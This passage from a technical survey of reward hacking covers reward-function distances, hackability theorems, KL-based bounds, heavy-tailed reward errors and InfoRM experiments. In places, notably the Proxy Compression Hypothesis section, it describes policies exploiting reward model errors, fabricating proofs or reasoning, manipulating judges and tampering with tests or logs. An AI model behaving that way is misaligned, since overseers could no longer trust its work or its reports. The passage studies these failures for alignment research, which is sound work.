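- If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.
- Some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.

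The first line limits how much of the range of r₁ can be lost by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under r₂. The second line shows that some such switch does lose an amount proportional to d. Both results assume finite sets of states and actions, with every state reachable. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both guarantees differs from theirs by at most constant factors.

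The regret in these bounds also covers policies that do not maximise the learned score. In the three-response example, a policy that does maximise it always gives the second response and loses 1 of the 2 available points. Training can lose more if it starts with a policy that always gives the first response and ends with one that picks the second or third with equal probability. Both policies have an average learned score of 1, but the average true reward falls from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 75% of its range.

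The constant U may be large. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with −1, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for one bad response, which it scores at 2. If steps 2 and 3 use ordinary vector length, the distance is only 0.003, but maximising the learned score picks the bad response and loses the entire range of true reward. U must be at least 333 here, and real prompts have far more than a million possible responses.

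Skalse and colleagues compared distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies at 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, but they would be too noisy to measure how close a reward model was to the true reward.

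### The angle between proxy and true reward

A STARC distance amounts to the angle between two reward functions, treated as directions in a space where each policy is a point. A policy's coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in the reward function's direction.

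*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this picture to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then hurts. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy from a point inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can go no further in that direction and has to follow the face instead, which may lower the true reward.

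The three responses show this in two dimensions. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and their proxy scores are 1, 2 and 0. The angle between the two is 60 degrees. The policy starts by choosing at random and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point in training | Chance of each response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Third response eliminated | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
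| End | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first the policy replaces the third response with the second, which scores higher on both rewards. Once the third response is gone, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by replacing the first response, which has the highest true reward, with the second. Training with a KL penalty follows a smoother path but has a similar result. The true reward peaks at about 1.15 when β is close to 1, and falls back towards 1 as β gets smaller.

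Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. If the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector, measured without the part that affects all policies equally. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, this stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the training path. The guarantee covers every true reward of a given size within the angle θ.

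In the example, the gain is 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 1.22, so training stops at the peak. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 25 degrees would use a threshold of 0.60 and continue training to the end.

The researchers tested these ideas on random rewards in small simulated environments and created each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every reward within the angle, when only one of them is the true one. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real reward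 models fail.

### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant across policies or both put all policies in the same order. This holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, but the theorem includes both.

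One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 point for each clean room, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot can't choose at random which rooms to clean, it has eight possible plans, and the two rewards never rank any two of them in opposite orders.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan is to clean only the kitchen, and another is to clean the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise do nothing. The kitchen plan has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The random plan has an expected true reward of 0.5 and an expected proxy reward of 0.33, so the worse plan scores higher on the proxy.

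The same construction works in general when policies can mix whole plans at random. Expected reward is linear, so mixing the best and worst plans produces every value in between on both scales. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way from worst to best by the true reward, but none of the way by the proxy. A mixture that picks the best plan with a probability between zero and a third therefore beats the kitchen plan on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. Such conflicts are avoided only if every plan is at the same position on both scales, which makes the two orderings identical.

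Policies that choose afresh in each state can't always reproduce these mixtures, so Skalse and colleagues use a more general argument. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. The policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy form such a set, so training well does not remove the problem. A KL budget doesn't remove it either if the starting policy gives every response some chance, because any budget above zero allows all sufficiently small changes. A language model with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to make every small change, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

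Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two non-constant rewards rank the policies in either the same order or exactly opposite orders. Even with this correction, the theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, not that training on human comparisons will find it.

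### How much harm follows?

Hackability is a very strict test. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned scores are 2, 1.000001 and 0, the pair is hackable, but the loss would be too small to notice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that training is unlikely to find, such as one that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nearly every reward model that has lost information about which policies are better will fail the test, so it is more useful to ask how much true reward can be lost by optimising the learned one.

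*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more lenient definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that are correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference policy chooses at random, the proxy with scores of 1, 2 and 0 is narrowly not hackable, because the reference policy and the optimised policy both have a true reward of 1.

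For language models, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain in true reward r from optimising a proxy r̂ with KL penalty β:

gain = Cov(r, e^(r̂/β) / E[e^(r̂/β)]),

where the covariance and the expectation are over responses from the starting policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, the gain is 0.15. Optimising the true reward with the same penalty would gain 0.58, so using the proxy costs 0.42 points. The authors describe this cost as growing exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β. That growth can't continue indefinitely if rewards are bounded, and in the example the cost never exceeds 1 point.

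A developer can estimate the gain before training by sampling responses from the starting policy, but only if someone can supply the true reward of each sample. The other measures in this section have the same problem. EPIC and STARC compare a learned reward with the true one, and the stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the two. Gleave and colleagues say that comparison with the true reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks".

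They suggest some partial substitutes for knowing the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if a carefully built reference reward is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true one. A developer could then spend heavily on one reference and compare many cheaper models with it, but would still have to justify the claim that the reference is within 0.1 of the true reward. Another suggestion is to train reward models by several methods and trust the largest group that agree. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if all the models learned from raters who favoured long answers.

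## Why can a small average error become a large failure?

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on responses that the policy produced before training. Training shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and these are likely to include overrated ones. Rate-distortion theory averages error over one fixed distribution, so a limit on that average does not limit the error after training. Other properties of the error, such as its largest value or how quickly large errors become rare, do limit it, but developers can seldom learn these from labels.

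### One bad response in a million

Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One response in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1. The average error is about 0.000001. A set of 100,000 comparisons between random responses has an 83% chance of not including the bad response.

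Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to use a reward model. It draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If n is 2²⁰, the chance that no sample is bad is (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰), or about 37%. The chosen response is therefore worthless the other 63% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

This does not require an unlimited KL budget. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that best-of-n sampling moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most

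ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats, which is 18.6 bits here. The actual figure is 11.7 bits, because so many responses tie. A policy that spent all 18.6 bits on the bad response could give it 94% of the time.

As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy shifts abruptly to the bad response. It gives that response 0.014% of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, 2% when β is 0.05, and 94% when β is 0.03. A developer who tested the policy at β = 0.1 would see almost no sign of the problem.

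A code that uses as few bits as possible for a given average error would leave out a rare bad response. Suppose one of 2²⁰ equally likely responses is bad. Recording which one takes 20 bits. If the allowed average error is 0.000001, the code can save all 20 bits by treating every response as good, because it is then wrong about only one response in 2²⁰, which is slightly less than 0.000001.

The direction of the error also matters. If the reward model instead scored one excellent response in 2²⁰ as 0, the average error could be just as small, but the policy would miss only one good response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a less obvious kind of harm, in which a bad response gets a middling score. The score is too low for training to favor the response in the end, but it is above the policy's current average, so training can stall near that response.

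A high correlation between proxy and true reward does not rule out failure either. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the starting policy gives two responses 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation under the starting policy is 0.88. Fully optimising the proxy still lowers the average true reward from 0.74 to 0.40, because it selects the third response, which has the highest proxy reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the policy would mostly give the first response, and the average true reward would rise from 0.74 to 0.85.

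### The change-of-measure bound

The following derivation shows what a developer must know about the error to limit it after optimisation. Let X be the proxy reward minus the true reward, Q the starting policy, P the optimised policy and t any positive number.

1. Define a third policy R that favours overrated responses, with R(y) = Q(y) · e^(tX(y)) / E_Q[e^(tX)].
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so D(P‖R) ≥ 0.
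3. By the definition of R, D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) − t · E_P[X] + ln E_Q[e^(tX)].
4. Therefore E_P[X] ≤ (D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(tX)]) / t.

The left side is the average error after optimisation. The right side contains the KL divergence, here in nats, and the exponential moment E_Q[e^(tX)], which averages over the starting policy and gives much more weight to large errors than to small ones. The bound holds for every t, so we can choose the t that makes the right side smallest.

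Errors with the same average can have different exponential moments. The table compares three kinds of error with the same average under the starting policy. The last column gives the largest average error that a policy can reach with a KL budget of one bit.

| Error under the starting policy | Average before | Largest average after |
|---|---|---|
| Every response overrated by 2⁻²⁰ | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
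| One response in 2²⁰ overrated by 1 | 0.000001 | 0.068 |
| One response in 2³⁰ overrated by 1,024 | 0.000001 | 43 |

The bound is much more useful if large errors are at least as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. In that case ln E_Q[e^(t(X − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2, where μ is the average error and σ measures its spread. Choosing the t that gives the tightest bound shows that optimisation can raise the average error by at most σ√(2D), with D again in nats. For a budget of 18.6 bits, this limit is about 5σ. Mroueh uses the same argument to limit how much the reward itself can rise.

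For a Gaussian error, σ is the standard deviation. For the bad response in the first example, the standard deviation is about 0.001, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.19. A developer who put the standard deviation into the formula would underestimate the possible error by a factor of nearly 200.

### Low error does not exclude the worst outcome

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) generalises the example. It defines a proxy as catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the true value to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the agent uses. It proves that a catastrophic proxy can differ from the true values on only one state in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect. The paper illustrates this with a railway junction that has four settings. The proxy values three of them correctly but gives the highest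 score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to misjudge all of them and one other state, because an optimiser might otherwise settle on a perfect state that the proxy also rates as perfect. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists for every positive error tolerance. The proof adds a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state.

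These results prove that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and the same is true of the theorem that almost every imperfect reward is hackable. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function unnatural and say that estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies.

The results also concern unlimited optimisation, whereas a KL budget offers some protection against thin spikes in the proxy reward. If a set of responses has probability q under the starting policy, a policy with a budget of D bits can produce them at most (D + 1)/log₂(1/q) of the time. With 10 bits and q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 11%. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss from those responses is also at most 0.11, however high their proxy scores.

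An agent that acts over many steps can collect the same small reward error repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can pursue a goal worth M points or stay in an intermediate state that is only a means to it. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 points for each step spent in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything more, so staying in the intermediate state earns a higher average proxy reward. If M is 20 and the wait is 1,000 steps, staying earns 1 point per step, while pursuing the goal earns about 0.02.

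### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL budget can fail when proxy rewards have no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. For a heavy-tailed variable X, the exponential moment E[e^(λX)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the change-of-measure bound gives no limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is a real danger and not just a weakness of the bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

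Suppose a response from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Only one response in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. A policy that gives one of those responses once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.0004 bits because the change affects so few answers. If the probability of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 17.6 bits.

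The remaining 99,999 answers are the same as before, so the average true reward hardly changes unless the exceptional answers are extremely good or bad. "Catastrophic" here means that the proxy reward becomes very large while the true reward stays where it started, which is milder than what Cross and colleagues mean by the word. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this useless kind of over-optimisation the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful kind the strong Goodhart's law. They prove that the tail of the error determines which applies.

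Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find the policies in their theorem, and that a bounded reward avoids the problem. Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence of order 2, log₂ Σ P(y)²/Q(y), which penalises large increases in probability much more. This divergence is about 27 bits for the policy that gives extreme answers once in 100,000 times. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL and higher-order Rényi penalties on heavy-tailed proxies. As the proxy reward increased, the reward used for evaluation rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but rose more consistently with the proxy under the Rényi penalties.

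Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested did not appear heavy-tailed. When they used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately Gaussian. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best string scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 19 bits of divergence from the original chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it does not rule out a heavy tail.

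### Is the error independent of the true reward?

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimisation works well even when the errors are large. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent Gaussians with variances of 1 and 4. Under a KL penalty β, the mean true reward rises by 1/β and the mean error by 4/β, so a fifth of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues state a general theorem: if the true reward has no upper limit, its mean increases without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, which is stricter than their definition of a light tail. With an exponential tail, there is no optimal policy once β is small enough, because a policy can always raise its score by more than the KL penalty increases.

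Independence is the more doubtful assumption. We can write any proxy U as the true reward V plus an error X, where X = U − V, but this does not make X independent of V. If U and V are independent standard Gaussians, for example, the error is light-tailed but has a correlation of −0.71 with V. Optimising U then increases the error and leaves V unchanged.

A real reward model is not that bad, because training makes it resemble the true reward. It is also plausible that some errors are independent of the true reward, such as a bonus for a trick that fools raters equally often in good and bad answers. Independence is much less plausible for unfamiliar responses, where the reward model may be responding to features that happened to accompany quality in the training data. Its score for those responses may measure a different quantity that agreed with the true reward in training, rather than the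 true reward plus noise.

Even if a reward model's error averages zero at every level of true reward, selecting for higher proxy scores can stop improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because responses with a true reward that high are far rarer. They report that the average true reward approaches 0 as one selects for ever higher proxy scores. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the range in which errors occur, but their conclusion still holds because the true reward stops improving.

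*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error and true reward are independent, and describes a case in which a lighter tail makes the true goal fall to zero faster. Experiments find that true reward can fall under strong optimisation. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, so they think this fall probably happens because error and true reward depend on each other.

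### An exact formula for the wrong reward

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for how much optimisation raises the reward that the policy is trained on. Let π₀ be the starting policy and π the optimal policy under a KL penalty β. Since π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), the reward of any response is

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant.

Averaging this over π, averaging it again over π₀ and subtracting gives

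gain in r = β · [D(π‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose scores differ by one point, β = 1 raises the probability of the better one to 73%. The two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.231 points. This result is exact and requires no assumption about tails, whereas Mroueh's square-root formula requires one and gives only an upper limit.

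But if the policy is trained on a proxy, the formula gives the gain in proxy reward. With one bad response in 2²⁰ and β = 0.03, it correctly predicts a proxy gain of 0.47, while the true reward falls by 0.47. If the bad response had really been worth 1, the policy, the Jeffreys divergence and the predicted gain would have been the same.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a bound that does use an average error. The true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward is at most

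C · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy),

with both quantities measured under the starting policy. In the worst case, C is e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute value of either reward. For the bad response with β = 1, the bound is 0.000004 points, so a small average error does guarantee a small loss when optimisation is this weak. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 2,300 points, although the actual loss is only 0.00007.

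Averaging several reward models can reduce the error itself. Suppose three models each give a different rare, worthless response a score of 1 instead of 0 and score everything else correctly. Each of those responses then averages 0.33, which is below the 0.5 of an ordinary response, so optimizing the average score does not favor them. If all three models overrate the same response, its average score is still 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, as is also true of human raters. Reward models built from the same language model are likely to share errors.

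### Does what is missing predict how the policy fails?

Sometimes knowing what a proxy omits is enough to predict what will go wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several valuable attributes that compete for limited resources. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

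Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

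| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The prediction depends on competition for resources. If revenue and engagement quality had resource limits separate from those on diversity and well-being, raising the first two would take nothing from the latter two, and the model would not predict whether the latter two rose or fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the agent could hold the ignored attributes fixed, every gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in true utility, but it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

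In rate-distortion theory, a recommender that spent no bits on diversity would still give it the same average weight for every user, whereas a proxy that ignores diversity gives it no weight. Suppose the recommender gives diversity and well-being half the weight that a particular user does. Optimising this proxy sets those two attributes to 3.2 each and the other two to 6.3 each, for a true utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. Ignoring diversity and well-being leads to a true utility of 14.1.

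Wrong trade-offs can be much worse than this. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but combine the attributes differently from how people do. They prove that optimising such a proxy can lead to any point where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, the proxy for a restaurant's AI system rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the plan that scores highest may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

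In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when losing the attributes a proxy ignores makes things worse overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a condition called compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Optimising the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total utility of about 4.25. That is worse than the 6 from starting with both features at 3, but slightly better than the 4 from starting with both at 2. Compactness is too weak to explain why only the first case fails, since it holds in both. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly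 fail with such functions too.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If optimisation then settles on a final state, that state must be worse than the start. The condition is sufficient for this loss but not necessary. The recommender does not satisfy it, because with well-being at zero and the other three attributes equal, true utility would be 17.3, above the initial 16. Optimising the proxy still lowers true utility to 14.1, because diversity falls to zero as well.

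Neth concludes more broadly from this that a utility function covering everything of value is too complicated to write down, and that maximising a simpler one eventually does harm. The argument concerns the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins. Its results are also about proxies that ignore some features entirely. A reward model takes the whole response as input and may give a little weight to almost everything, so it is unclear how well the results apply to it.

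Changing the proxy along the way could help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly choosing a new proxy can lead to the best possible state, if the agent holds all other attributes fixed at each step. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure how much each attribute matters in every state, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He finds it more realistic to stop optimizing when outcomes start getting worse, but the designer has to notice in time.

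### How many bits would a safe proxy need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a rate-distortion result for optimised proxies. They measure the true reward an agent obtains by maximising the proxy, and ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the outcome to be acceptable.

In their model, a designer specifies a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model has two reference points. One is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as a robot's policy of falling over and lying still. The other is the value of competently maximising a reward function unrelated to the true one, which they expect to be much lower. They call performance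 catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V between the two.

Let v be the value of maximising the best unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that results. Let a be the largest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. To reach the threshold V, the proxy needs at least

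(1/a) · [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/a appears because most good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many of them in advance.

If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is more information than 300,000 binary labels can hold, but a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters could store it. With an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, slightly above the earlier estimate of 2.2 billion for that model's capacity. Information from both pretraining and labels counts towards these totals.

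The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that good outcomes are no easier or harder to attain than bad ones. The first assumption fits human values very poorly, since someone who objects to a blackout in one town will almost certainly object to a similar blackout in the next.

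Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where a is now the largest attainability of any group. They argue that this changes little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which may be true of narrow groups. But if the groups are broad, such as all the futures in which the power grid keeps working, a capable agent can probably reach at least one outcome in a group. When a is one half, the minimum falls from millions of bits to about 5. The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on how far human judgements generalise, which the theorem takes as given.

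The bound also applies only to an agent that maximises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy using at most that many bits improves on the uninformed policy if a KL penalty keeps optimisation weak enough. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, and it does not specify how strong the penalty should be.

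## What do experiments show about compression and reward hacking?

Experiments show that a reward model can be harder to exploit when it keeps less information about each response, if the information it drops has little to do with what people want. They also show that the gain from optimising a reward model grows very slowly with the number of comparisons in its training data. None of the experiments below measures how much information about human values a reward model has lost, so they do not directly test whether that loss causes hacking.

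### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three causes acting together. Objective compression reduces the many things people care about to one score. Optimisation amplification occurs when training pushes the policy towards responses for which the score is a poor guide. Co-adaptation occurs when the reward model and the policy change together and develop the same blind spots. In this account, features such as length and a deferential tone survive the compression, dominate the score and are easy for the policy to produce. More capable policies go on to fabricate their reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and eventually tamper with the tests or logs that the judge relies on.

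The hypothesis cannot predict how much hacking a given amount of compression will cause, because it does not specify a source distribution, a rate or a distortion measure. It only suggests a more limited claim about responses that receive the same score.

Suppose a policy answers hard mathematics questions with a valid proof 30% of the time, a fabricated proof 10% of the time, and an admission that it has no answer 60% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The reward model scores the admission correctly but gives both kinds of proof 0.75, their average true reward under the starting policy. The optimal policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of both kinds of proof by the same factor, so valid proofs remain three times as common as fabricated ones. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward rises towards 0.75, so optimising the reward model's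 score helps even though the model has lost information.

Wang and colleagues argue that training pushes policies into such blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. If fabricated proofs are easier to learn, training might reverse the ratio to one valid proof for every three fabricated ones. The average score would still be 0.75, but the true reward would be 0.25. Researchers could check for this by counting both kinds of proof before and after training. If hacking appeared while such ratios stayed the same, merging could not be the cause, and it would be more likely that the reward model had scored a whole group of responses too high.

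A broader test would be to train several reward models on labels that carry different amounts of information about the same values, then optimise policies against each model equally hard. If policies exploited the models trained on more informative labels just as badly as the others, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### InfoRM

Some researchers add compression to reward models on purpose. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used an information bottleneck in which the relevant variable is the annotator's choice. If X is the pair of responses, Y the choice and S the reward model's internal description of the responses, their aim was to maximise

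I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y),

where I(X;S|Y) is the information that the description carries about the responses beyond what the choice already reveals, and β is the price of that extra information. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network, so they maximised a lower bound on the objective instead:

1. The network reads a prompt and a response, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 numbers.
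2. It draws each number at random from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The 128 numbers are the description.
3. A small second network converts the description into a score.
4. The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times a penalty for each response. The penalty is the KL divergence between the Gaussians in step 2 and standard Gaussians, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

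A number that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information about the response. Averaged over responses, the penalty is at least I(X;S), which is at least I(X;S|Y), so if the penalty is small, the description holds little extra information.

Suppose one of the numbers has a mean of +1 for responses with some feature and −1 for responses without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25), or about 0.82 nats per response. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.16 to the loss on a pair. A feature that predicts 80% of choices correctly lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by about 0.19, so training should keep it. A feature that predicts 70% lowers the loss by only 0.08, so training should drop it or store it less precisely. The bottleneck therefore removes features that predict choices weakly,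 whether or not people care about them.

To observe hacking directly, Miao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, known as a gold model. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. In one version they reversed a quarter of the labels, so each label carried at most 0.19 bits of information about the gold model's preference. They then trained a policy against each smaller reward model.

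With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, and the reversed labels made the problem much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. The reward models stayed fixed while the policies trained, so the fall in the gold score shows that hacking does not require co-adaptation. A KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model too, but the policy improved much less once the penalty coefficient exceeded 0.001.

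In another experiment, InfoRM and an ordinary reward model were trained on Anthropic's human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy 54.5% of the time and the ordinary one 12.0% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the ordinary policy was trained with a KL penalty, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's 49.0% of the time and the ordinary one 19.5% of the time. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, at 73.7% and 73.6%, so that test alone would have given no reason to expect such different policies. They differed more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions unlike the training data, where InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 40.6%.

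### Detecting hacking in the compressed description

Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised responses tend to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed description, and used this to build a warning signal called the Cluster Separation Index. To compute it, they group the trained policy's responses into clusters, multiply the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, and add up the results. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 10 form another at a distance of 20, the index is 45 + 200 = 245. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared. They propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

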